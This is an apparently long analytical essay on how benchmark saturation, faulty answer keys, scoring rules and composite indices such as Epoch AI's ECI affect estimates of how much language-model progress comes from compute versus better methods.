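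In the revised version, Li credits the critics, removes the penalty for wrong answers, and drops 89 faulty questions. The new R² of 0.910 comes from a different scoring rule, so it doesn't show that the original figure was right. Estimates for closed models remain very sensitive to these choices. Li first put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, the critics' corrections gave about 1.5 trillion, and Li's revised estimate is 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. A study of frontier compute therefore can't use the probes to fill in missing model sizes.

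Refusals may also distort the trend, because a model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it could have answered correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21 points lower than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and at one of the harder levels it refused 85% of the questions, compared with 15% for the older model. If newer open models also refuse more often, their knowledge may have improved somewhat despite the flat trend.

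### Why parameters are not compute

Li measures progress at a fixed number of parameters rather than at fixed compute, as do Xiao and colleagues. The density calculation assumes that the reference model was trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 10 trillion gets a higher density even if its developer used the same methods. Benjamin and Lawrence raise the possibility that the densing law arose simply because developers used more compute on small models.

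For factual recall, the distinction between model size and compute can reverse the result. Suppose recall depended only on size, and a developer trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens, then another of the same size on 15 trillion. The two would score the same, although the second used 7.5 times as much compute. In a regression on compute, methods would appear to have become 7.5 times less efficient, even though the developer had only chosen to train a small model for longer.

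Mixtures of experts have the opposite effect, because they can store facts even in parameters that are inactive for a given token. Among the 41 in Li's sample, total parameters predicted scores better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Benjamin and Lawrence think these figures exaggerate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, which leaves little variation to measure. They still conclude from other comparisons that a mixture of experts with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as an ordinary model of that size.

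DeepSeek V3 has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones. By Li's slope, an 18-fold difference in size corresponds to about 20 points. An ordinary model with as many total parameters would need 18 times the compute to train on the same text, so on a test of obscure facts, using a mixture of experts could be equivalent to using up to 18 times as much compute. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a factor of only two for the same technique when they measured progress by loss. So a skill can be closely tied to model size and still benefit greatly from a better algorithm.

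Controlled experiments suggest that the best balance between model size and amount of training text depends on the skill. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets of up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, they compared larger models trained on less text with smaller ones trained on more. Knowledge questions favoured larger models, whereas programming, which stood in for reasoning, favoured more text.

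The training text might have caused this, since 58% of it was rich in facts and only 20% contained code. To check, Roberts and colleagues varied these proportions at the smallest budget. Knowledge still favoured larger models when facts and code had equal shares of the text. They suspect that facts are harder to compress, which is also Li's explanation.

Even at constant compute, a general shift towards small models trained on a lot of text would therefore look like algorithmic progress on a programming test and like decline on a knowledge test. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to avoid this problem. It infers a few underlying skills from 12 benchmarks and estimates separate effects of parameters and training text on each skill. It also lets each model family have its own efficiency at each skill. Adding release date to this statistical model would give an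 estimate of progress for each skill that did not depend on how developers divided their compute between parameters and training text.

### A tenfold gap on a common-sense test

The share of performance due to compute may also be different for common sense. HellaSwag tests this skill by having a model choose the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. One comparison covered three model families, each trained with one recipe at several sizes. DeepMind's Gopher matched the HellaSwag scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia with about a tenth of the compute, even though DeepMind followed the less efficient scaling rule from before Chinchilla.

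Gopher dates from 2021 and the other two families from 2023, so the gap can't be due to progress over time. A regression on compute and release date using only these models would show methods becoming ten times worse. Differences between developers are a more likely cause, and training data may explain much of the gap. DeepMind's collection had about 20 times as much text from books as the one used for the other two families, as well as a large archive of news. But nobody has tested how much the extra text contributed, and a tenfold reduction in compute on HellaSwag doesn't imply the same reduction in mathematics or factual recall.

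### How firmly the skills can be ranked

Recall of obscure facts is the skill most strongly linked to scale. The evidence is fairly firm for open models, because the flat trend held up under an adversarial check and the controlled experiments support it. But the link is with total parameters, and its strength is little help in estimating how much of the improvement in recall came from training compute.

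Mathematics seems to depend least on scale, since it is the only skill for which the attainable score at fixed pretraining compute clearly kept rising. This evidence is moderately strong, but it doesn't show whether the gains came from better general methods, longer answers or training aimed at the test. Instruction-following seems similar, though the attainable score on IFEval rose less, and mainly in 2024. Performance on tests of academic knowledge such as MMLU-Pro depends on scale more than mathematics does, but less than recall of obscure facts.

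The evidence on reasoning is too mixed to support a single conclusion. Zhang and colleagues found that the limits on BBH, MUSR and GPQA barely moved at fixed compute, but in Li's comparison GPQA Diamond improved faster at fixed model size than any other test. Li's data extend to a later date, hold parameters fixed instead of compute, and use scores that developers obtained under their own conditions. Any of these differences could account for the disagreement, so a researcher could make performance on the same science questions appear to depend on scale or not by changing what is held constant and how much reasoning the models may do.

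## What saturation does to the estimates

A benchmark can show the effect of compute or of better methods only while scores can still change noticeably. Near the top of the scale, a model trained with ten times the compute may gain only half a point, and near the bottom, models of every size may fail almost every question. Converting scores to log-odds corrects for part of this by stretching both ends of the scale. But the correction works fully only if a perfect model would score 100% and a model with no ability would score 0%, and many benchmarks don't meet both conditions.

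### A ceiling below 100%

Suppose 3% of a test's questions have a wrong answer in the key. A model that answers them correctly gets no credit, so the highest attainable score is 97%, and a model with true accuracy p scores 0.97 × p. A developer trains two models with the same methods but gives the larger one 100 times the compute. The true compute slope is 1, so the extra compute adds 2 log-odds:

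| | Smaller model | Larger model | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95.3% | 99.3% | |
| True log-odds | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Score with the faulty key | 92.4% | 96.4% | |
| Log-odds of that score | 2.50 | 3.27 | 0.78 |

The larger model gets only 0.7% of the questions wrong, but its score implies an error rate of 3.6% because the answer key contains mistakes. Near the top of the scale, log-odds depend almost entirely on the error rate, so these mistakes hide about 60% of the gain, and the slope appears to be 0.39.

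A slope that is too low inflates the compute factor. Suppose a researcher has measured the gain from better methods elsewhere, on models in the middle of the scale, and found δ = 0.5:

- With the true slope: 10^(0.5 / 1) ≈ 3.2
- With the apparent slope: 10^(0.5 / 0.39) ≈ 19

If compute grew 100-fold, its share of the combined growth would seem to be 61%, when it is really 80%.

### When the newest models reach the ceiling

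The same faulty key can also hide algorithmic progress. Suppose better methods add 2 log-odds at every scale, the same gain as 100 times the compute when the slope is 1. The table shows the log-odds of the scores, with the true values in brackets.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old methods | New methods | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 0.89 (1) | 2.50 (3) | 1.61 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.77 (2) | 3.00 (4) | 1.23 |
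| 10²⁵ | 2.50 (3) | 3.27 (5) | 0.78 |

Among the largest models, the new methods seem to add only 0.78 to the log-odds. A researcher who knows the correct slope from less capable models would calculate a compute factor of 6 instead of 100. With 100-fold growth in compute, compute's share would appear to be 72% instead of 50%. Further improvements in methods would hardly change the estimate, because log-odds on this test cannot exceed 3.48.

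The direction of the error therefore depends on which models are used to estimate the slope and which are used to estimate δ. A single regression on all six models gives a slope of 0.60 and a δ of 1.20. Both are about 40% too low, so their ratio is nearly right, and the estimated compute factor is 105. Real datasets seldom cover the same range of compute in both periods, so researchers can't assume the errors will cancel.

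It is safer to compare the compute used by models with equal scores. In the table, the new model with 10²³ FLOP and the old one with 10²⁵ both have log-odds of 2.50, which gives the correct factor of 100. The faulty key lowers both scores equally. Any other distortion of the scale that kept the models in the same order would also leave this factor unchanged.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good y-axis. Saying how much better one model is than another requires a scale on which one unit always means the same improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and Lewis thinks no existing measure provides one. If so, neither the compute slope nor δ has a fixed meaning, and it is hard to say whether progress has sped up. Taking a compute factor from equal scores partly answers this objection, because it requires only that higher scores mean better models.

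If a method saves more compute at larger scales, the savings factor estimated by matching scores depends on the score chosen. Matching scores also becomes less precise near a test's ceiling. On the faulty test, another tenfold increase in compute would raise the best model's score by only 0.4 points, so a small error in the score could change the matched compute several-fold.

### A test can be saturated at 50%

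An error rate of 3% is low compared with the rates in the first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's advanced mathematics test. Epoch AI puts those at 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. If models never match a faulty answer, the highest attainable scores are 57% and 60%.

A model that scored 50% on Tiers 1–3 would have solved 88% of the sound problems, though its score would have looked average. A rise from 30% to 50% is a gain of 0.85 log-odds on the original scale and 1.86 after correction. A researcher who fitted the uncorrected scores would therefore find less than half the true slope over this range.

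Epoch AI now rescales the old results so that the highest attainable score counts as 100%. If a model has results on both the original and corrected versions, Epoch AI's combined score uses only the corrected one. But these corrections depend on someone having checked the questions, and an average score gives researchers little reason to do so.

### Why large models show a flatter slope

A ceiling should make the compute slope flatter among the largest models, and Mertens and colleagues found this pattern on MMLU-Pro. Among the major developers' models, the slope was 1.096 (standard error 0.240) below the median training compute and 0.467 (standard error 0.116) above it. The difference is more than twice its standard error, but the standard errors are rough because each half contains models from only a few developers.

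Saturation can explain only a little of this difference, because the scores were too low. With a ceiling of c, the apparent slope at true accuracy p is the true slope multiplied by

(1 − p) / (1 − c × p)

For models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP in the last period, the upper-half regression predicts a score of 46% for Meta and 63% for OpenAI. A ceiling of 97% would lower the slope by 3–5% at those scores. Even at GPT-4.5's score of 84.6%, the highest in the dataset, it would lower the slope by 17%. The ceiling would have to be about 75% to lower the slope from 1.096 to 0.467 at a score of 63%, but GPT-4.5 scored higher than that.

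Errors in the compute figures are a more likely cause. Overstated figures, like the one for DeepSeek V3, move some of the largest models to the right on the graph, which flattens the line. Another possible cause is that developers scaled model size and training text unevenly, as Meta did with Llama 3. Returns may also really diminish on a test of academic knowledge once models know most of the material.

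The lower half could be distorted too. Its regression predicts that a Meta model from the first period with 10²² FLOP would score only 2.8% after adjustment for guessing. At that level, small errors in the adjustment have large effects. On a test with ten options per question, raw scores of 11% and 12% become 1.1% and 2.2%, a difference of 0.7 log-odds. Subtracting too much for guessing makes the slope among weak models too steep, and subtracting too little makes it too flat.

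The other curves that Mertens and colleagues tried replace a score y with y^v before taking log-odds:

ln(y^v / (1 − y^v))

Ordinary log-odds correspond to v = 1. The researchers used 0.7 and 1.2. Their similar results are useful evidence that the exact shape of the curve matters little, but they don't test for a lower ceiling. All three versions still assume that a perfect model scores 100%, and they differ mainly at the bottom of the scale:

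| Rise in score | v = 0.7 | v = 1 | v = 1.2 | v = 1, ceiling of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 5% | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.95 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.31 |

For scores above 90%, changing v makes almost no difference to the gain, while setting a ceiling of 97% nearly doubles it. Omitting the ceiling matters little for this dataset, but on a test where many models score above 90%, changing only v would make the estimates look more reliable than they are.

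Saturation may have had a larger effect on the estimates for mathematics. In Zhang and colleagues' data, frontier models' scores on MATH Level 5 did not clearly rise with compute. But even a model with 13 billion parameters could reach 94%, which left much larger models little room to do better, so the lack of a trend is only weak evidence that compute doesn't matter for mathematics.

### When every model scores near zero

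Researchers often replace a saturated test with a much harder one, which can have the opposite problem. Suppose a new test has 100 questions, and a tenfold increase in compute raises a model's chance of solving each one from 0.1% to 1%. That is a gain of 2.3 log-odds, more than twice the gain in the examples above. But the smaller model has a 90% chance of solving none of the questions, and the larger one has a 37% chance. Often both score zero, and the log-odds of zero are undefined.

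Lucky guesses and shortcuts create a floor above zero, which flattens the slope just as a ceiling does. If models can get 2% of the questions right without the skill the test is meant to measure, a true rise from −6 to −4 log-odds would be measured as a rise from −3.77 to −3.24. If that rise came from using 100 times as much compute, the true slope would be 1 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, but the estimate would be 0.27.

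Scores on a benchmark can rise from near zero to the maximum within months. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in March 2026 that frontier models scored under 1% on its new reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, although humans could solve all of its environments. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

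Scores on the standard setup rose by at least 5.5 log-odds in eight months. At that pace, frontier models' scores would go from 10% to 90% in about six months. To separate the effect of compute from that of methods, researchers would need models of several sizes, from at least two periods, that all score in that range. Few developers release enough models in six months to make this possible.

The perfect score also has infinite log-odds, so a researcher has to replace it with a slightly lower score. Entering it as 99% gives log-odds of 4.6, and 99.9% gives 6.9. This arbitrary choice changes the result by more than a twofold error in the slope would over a tenfold increase in compute. The gap between the two setups isn't due to training compute either, since both scores come from the same model. Comparing a March score on the standard setup with a November score on the adapted one would attribute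 the effect of the adaptation to better training.

### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, so it seems to have no fixed ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR fits an S-curve to each agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that length, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes.

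Most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But by May, METR had added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Saturation was already making METR's time-horizon estimates imprecise with Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than 12 times the lower end, a difference of about two years of progress at the pace from 2019 to 2025.

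Cotra attributes the uncertainty to near-saturation, a shortage of very long tasks, and the fact that METR often had to guess how long those tasks take people. METR's David Rein, quoted by Understanding AI, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Such a result is compatible with either no improvement over the previous model or an enormous leap, so we can't learn much from it about how compute and methods contributed.

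Broken tasks also limit the success rates agents can reach. METR doesn't report the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 99% overall. The 50% horizon is much less sensitive to such errors.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans can also add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If performance is measured by the logarithm of the horizon,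 both the compute slope and δ would look unusually large for models whose horizons are growing from 2 to 30 minutes. Combining the slope from those models with δ from later ones would underestimate the compute factor.

In November 2026, METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the claim that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original collection.

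In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. The evaluation-design task helps show what AI can't yet do, but when every model fails, researchers can't tell whether more compute would help. METR can therefore have some tests at the ceiling and others at the floor. The longer tasks fill part of the gap, but the longer a task is, the harder it is to pay people to attempt it and measure how long they take.

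### How the scoring rule affects the link with compute

The way a benchmark converts answers into a score can obscure the effect of compute, even when scores are away from the floor and ceiling. Early research tested whether compute predicted scores at all. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) fitted S-curves to results for 36 model sizes on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks. It then predicted the larger models' results using only those of the smaller ones. For models with ten times the compute, the average error on whole benchmarks was 6 percentage points.

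The predictions were poor when all the smaller models scored low, because those scores gave little sign of when a steep rise would begin. Individual tasks, especially multiple-choice ones, were also harder to predict than whole benchmarks.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the difficulty with multiple-choice tests to the way they are scored. They used five families of models, most of them small by current standards, and followed each score from the model's raw probabilities to its final mark:

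1. The model assigns a probability to the correct answer among all the text it could produce. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions.
2. The scoring program considers only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The proportion of questions with a correlation above 0.75 fell to about 40%.
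3. The program gives one point if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise. This weakened the correlations further.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, the relationship between compute and score is weakened most by comparing the right answer with the wrong options. More compute steadily raises the probability a model gives to the right answer, but it may also raise the probability of a plausible wrong one, and the score depends on which is higher. Replacing all-or-nothing scoring with a smoother measure did not help much if that measure still compared the same few options.

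Random variation in scores mainly makes the compute factor less certain, because it doesn't flatten the compute slope on average. It also lowers R², and therefore compute's share of all the variation in scores. Two researchers could find the same slope on the same questions and still report different shares for compute because one recorded probabilities and the other recorded right and wrong answers. Averaging over thousands of questions reduces the problem but may not remove it.

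More recent work raises doubts about whether the relationship between scale and task scores is linear. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, using pretraining loss to measure scale. After a standard transformation, the relationship between loss and task scores was close to linear for only 18 of them (39%). On some of the others, performance fell as pretraining loss improved, or alternately rose and fell. Other tasks showed no trend, were too noisy to judge, or stayed near the floor and then rose suddenly.

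A regression would still give a slope for each of the other 28 tasks. A compute factor calculated from that slope would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on where the sampled models fell on an irregular curve.

The same task could also show different trends in different studies. Performance on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, where the questions had a different number of options. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one study only because the models were too similar, and the trend appeared in the other study, which covered a wider range of loss. A flat line is therefore not enough to show that a test is saturated.

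Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, offer a way to check whether a test still separates models. They define signal as the gap between the best and worst scores among models with similar compute, divided by the average score. Noise is the variation in one model's score near the end of training, also divided by its average. The ARC-Challenge score of one model with a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 saved versions, although the model had changed little.

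Across 30 benchmarks, the ratio of signal to noise predicted whether small models would rank training datasets in the same order as larger ones, with an R² of 0.63. Neither signal nor noise alone was a good predictor. On HellaSwag, for example, scores were very stable but so close together that even a small amount of noise could change the ranking. Saturation has the same effect because it removes the signal but leaves some of the noise.

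### Which remedies work

Log-odds remove the limit at 100%, but they don't correct for faulty questions, and they magnify noise near the ends of the scale. A difference of 1.7 percentage points equals about 0.07 log-odds around 50%, but about 0.43 between 95% and 96.7%. Meaningless differences among the best models can therefore distort a regression that gives every model equal weight. Giving less weight to extreme scores would reduce this problem.

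If researchers know the true ceiling c, they can replace log-odds with

ln(score / (c − score))

In the first example, this formula with c = 0.97 recovers the true values of 3 and 5. But near the ceiling the result is extremely sensitive to c:

| Assumed ceiling | Slope | Compute factor for δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% | 1.68 | 2.0 |
| 97% (correct) | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 98% | 0.63 | 6.2 |
| 100% (ordinary log-odds) | 0.39 | 19 |

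An approximate correction is better than none here, but overestimating the share of faulty questions by half a percentage point cuts the compute factor by more than a third. Checking the questions by hand, as was done for FrontierMath, is more reliable than estimating the highest achievable score from the results, because scores could also level off at 97% if the last 3% of the questions are very hard.

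Better scoring can help too. Heineman and colleagues found that replacing a count of right answers with a continuous measure based on probabilities improved both rankings and predictions. Removing noisy groups of questions also improved both, even when fewer than half remained. But outsiders often can't use probability-based measures for closed models because developers don't release the probabilities.

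Dropping saturated results is the simplest remedy, but dropping individual models can create a new bias. Suppose three models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP have log-odds of 1, 2 and 3, and three trained with 10²⁵ FLOP have 2, 3 and 4. The averages are 2 and 3, so the slope is 1 per tenfold increase in compute. If a researcher excludes every score above 95%, or 2.94 log-odds, the first group keeps 1 and 2, while the second keeps only 2. The averages become 1.5 and 2, and the slope falls to 0.5 because the cutoff removes the two best models from the larger-compute group but only one from the other. A better approach is to keep the high scores but treat them as minimums, since a model at the ceiling is at least as capable as its score indicates.

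Dropping a whole test avoids this bias but changes the mix of skills measured. The tests that saturate first are often those on which methods improved fastest, so an analysis of only the remaining tests can understate algorithmic progress. Replacement tests may overstate it. If designers keep only questions that current models fail, even the largest existing models start near zero, and compute seems to have made little difference. When scores later rise, the regression attributes most of the gain to the release date. Combining old and new tests into one score keeps more of the score range usable, but the estimate still depends on which tests are included. Researchers can check how much by repeating the analysis with only the tests that existed at the start of the period, using scores below the ceiling to match models from different years.

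## What changes when many benchmarks are combined into one score

A combined score lets researchers compare models that never took the same test, so they can keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks saturate. Epoch AI's ECI uses a method from a 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, who also used their combined score to estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Their figures imply that better methods account for roughly half of the frontier's recent gains, a much larger share than in the MMLU-Pro regression. But the sixfold estimate depends heavily on a dozen models, and small changes to the analysis change it a lot.

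### Joining the tests

Ho and colleagues give each model a single capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. They assume that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In log-odds, the formula becomes a straight line, α × (C − D).

The slope α sets how quickly scores on a benchmark rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. A model has to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. ARC-AGI therefore separates similar models more sharply than WeirdML does, but over a narrower range of ability.

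The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores that testing every model on every benchmark would have produced. They excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They adjusted every C, D and α together until the predicted scores were as close as possible to the real ones. They used no compute figures or release dates in the fit, so the scale does not assume that capability rises with either.

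A small example shows how overlap fills the gaps. An easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 2, and only the middle model has taken both:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | – |
| Middle | 92% | 17% |
| Late | – | 73% |

On the easy test, the middle model beats the early one by about 1.4 log-odds, and dividing by the slope gives a difference of 0.7 units of capability. On the hard test, the late model beats the middle one by 2.6 log-odds, or 1.3 units. The late model is therefore 2 units more capable than the early one, even though they have the same score on different tests. In real data the slopes are unknown too, so researchers need scores from several models on both tests.

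Even after newer models saturate the easy test, it can still separate older models, while the hard test can separate the newer ones. Linking the two tests depends on models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both. For this reason, Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. The scale is least reliable for the newest tests. Most models score close to zero on them, and Ho and colleagues think this makes their method overestimate how hard those tests are.

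The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. In the study, WinoGrande, an older common-sense test, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The ECI is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes one of the study's units equal to roughly 25 ECI points. The index has also grown, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models.

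The formula is simple, but it accounts for 86% of the variation in the study's scores. Capability also predicts the logarithm of METR's time horizon with an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

### From capability to a compute factor

To separate compute from methods, Ho and colleagues use a second formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the compute slope, and b is the quality of a model's methods. Comparing models within families that share a training recipe gives an estimate of k. Subtracting k × ln(F) from each model's capability then gives b. The last step is to measure how fast b rises among the models that led the field when they came out.

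The families are Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with 12 models between them. On average, k is 0.168. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, this means that ten times the compute adds 0.168 × 2.3, or about 0.39 units. Among leading models that were not distilled from larger ones, b rises by 0.297 units a year. The yearly compute factor is therefore

M = exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9

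This is the earlier formula M = 10^(δ/β) with natural logarithms in place of base-10 ones.

F leaves out answering compute, so b also includes some of the gain from longer answers. When a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the best result. Epoch AI does the same across levels of thinking effort when it calculates the ECI.

### One set of benchmarks, many estimates

The following estimates all use the same benchmarks and differ only in which models determine the slope. Brackets show 95% intervals.

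| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7–50) |
| All models with compute estimates | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7 (1.1–6.5) |

The slope matters so much because it enters the calculation twice. With a lower k, less of the frontier's improvement is attributed to compute, which leaves more for b, and the researchers then divide that larger b by the lower k. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, are 1.05 units apart. To match GPT-5, a developer with GPT-4's methods would need about 190 times GPT-4's compute by the Llama 2 slope, but about 6,300 times GPT-4's compute by the lower Llama 3.1 slope.

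Ho and colleagues could not explain why the Llama 3.1 slope is so low. Distillation could have caused it by making the smaller models unusually good for their compute, but as far as the researchers knew, Meta had not distilled those models. They were suspicious of the result but found no strong reason to exclude it. MIRI's analysis of catch-up progress criticises the study for basing its main estimate on only 12 models when its secondary estimates use more.

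Using every model with a compute estimate avoids that problem but brings back the correlation between compute and release date, so some of the gains from better methods are counted as gains from compute. Ho and colleagues therefore expect this k to be too high and the resulting compute factor too low. They estimate the factor at 2.7 a year if they follow the most capable models, and 3.5 if they follow the models with the highest b.

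Adding release date to the regression raised the estimate to 20-fold, with an interval from 7 to 40. The benchmarks and the basic form of the regression stayed the same, but including the date greatly reduced the share of performance attributed to compute.

Direct matching within narrow bands of capability gave yearly factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. Comparing models with similar compute instead gave capability gains of 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of 0.4. In a 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho estimates about tenfold a year once later training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

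### The share this implies

Ho and colleagues report how fast b rose but do not divide the growth in leading models' capability between compute and algorithms, though their figures allow a rough division. That capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Subtracting the yearly rise in b leaves the part due to compute. Dividing that part by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly factor by which compute would have to grow to produce it.

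| Source of k | Due to algorithms | Due to compute | Algorithms' share | Implied yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 0.21 | 0.34 | 38% | 4.7-fold |
| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 47% | 4.3-fold |
| Average of the three families | 0.30 | 0.25 | 54% | 4.5-fold |
| Llama | 0.30 | 0.25 | 55% | 4.0-fold |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 73% | 3.5-fold |

The results in the last column are all fairly close to the 4.1-fold yearly growth in compute cited earlier for notable models. This is a useful check because the calculation uses no outside estimate of compute growth.

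The division is still rough, because the two figures describe different sets of models. The 0.55 covers every model that led the field at its release, including closed ones whose training compute is unknown outside the company. The rise in b covers only undistilled models with a compute estimate. If the models missing from the second set improved mainly through better methods, the estimate of algorithms' share is too low. The rise in b is also very uncertain. With the Llama 2 slope, its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.47 units a year, which would put algorithms' share anywhere between 9% and 85%.

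In the central estimate, compute accounts for about 46% of the frontier's gain. In Mertens and colleagues' MMLU-Pro regression, it accounted for 81% of the combined growth between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Some of the difference probably comes from replacing a knowledge test with an index that includes mathematics and programming. But Mertens and colleagues also excluded reasoning models, used high outside estimates of compute for closed models, and estimated the slope from hundreds of models instead of three families. Any of these could explain much of the gap.

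### Families with different slopes

The disagreement between the Llama families is mild compared with the differences in an earlier study. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected eight benchmark results for each of 77 open models from 21 families. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variation. The first component was close to a general average and captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three captured about 97%.

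They then proposed that each family turns compute into these abilities at its own rate:

ability = θ × log₁₀(compute) + ν

Each model family has its own θ and ν, but the link from abilities to benchmark scores is the same for every model. Within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. This let the researchers use cheap, existing models to forecast performance on harder tasks. For example, they used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

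The slopes ranged from 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models to 0.58 for Code Llama, with 0.52 for Llama 2. An improvement of 0.13 in the first component corresponds to ten times the compute by the OPT slope, but only 1.8 times by the Llama 2 slope. Some of this range may come from the tests, because weak models like OPT score near the floor on several of them, where gains barely show. Any remaining difference would mean that Ho and colleagues' k has no single value, and that a slope averaged over three families from one developer may not apply to other model families.

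Ruan and colleagues deal with this by using Llama 2 as the reference family. They express a model's ability as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This is a compute factor with a stated baseline, though a different baseline would change the number.

### How the mix of tests sets the split

A combined score averages over only the skills in its tests, so its split between compute and methods is also an average. Suppose an index covers two skills, mathematics and knowledge, and compute grows 4.1-fold a year. Compute improves mathematics less than knowledge (k = 0.15 versus 0.20), but methods improve mathematics faster (b rises by 0.5 a year versus 0.1).

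| Weight on mathematics | Weight on knowledge | Yearly compute factor | Compute's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6 | 45% |
| 80% | 20% | 13.8 | 35% |

The models are the same in every row, but compute would appear to matter more in an index built mostly from knowledge tests than in one that favoured mathematics.

The weights in the ECI depend on which benchmarks it includes, even though nobody sets them by hand. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting one benchmark into two of similar difficulty would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same. This happens because their method uses each benchmark's average score, not results on individual questions. They chose averages because only averages are published for many benchmarks.

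Epoch AI's current list includes several benchmarks that test similar skills, such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two versions of OSWorld (a test of computer use), and at least four kinds of mathematics test. The newer version of the method lets each benchmark have its own level of noise, so noisier tests count for less, but two low-noise tests of the same skill still count twice.

Ho and colleagues also think their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. At fixed compute, the attainable score rose faster in mathematics than on knowledge tests, so this emphasis would raise the estimate of algorithmic progress. If designers add many reasoning tests just as developers start to train reasoning models, the index increasingly measures what the newest models do best, which could also exaggerate the 2024 acceleration.

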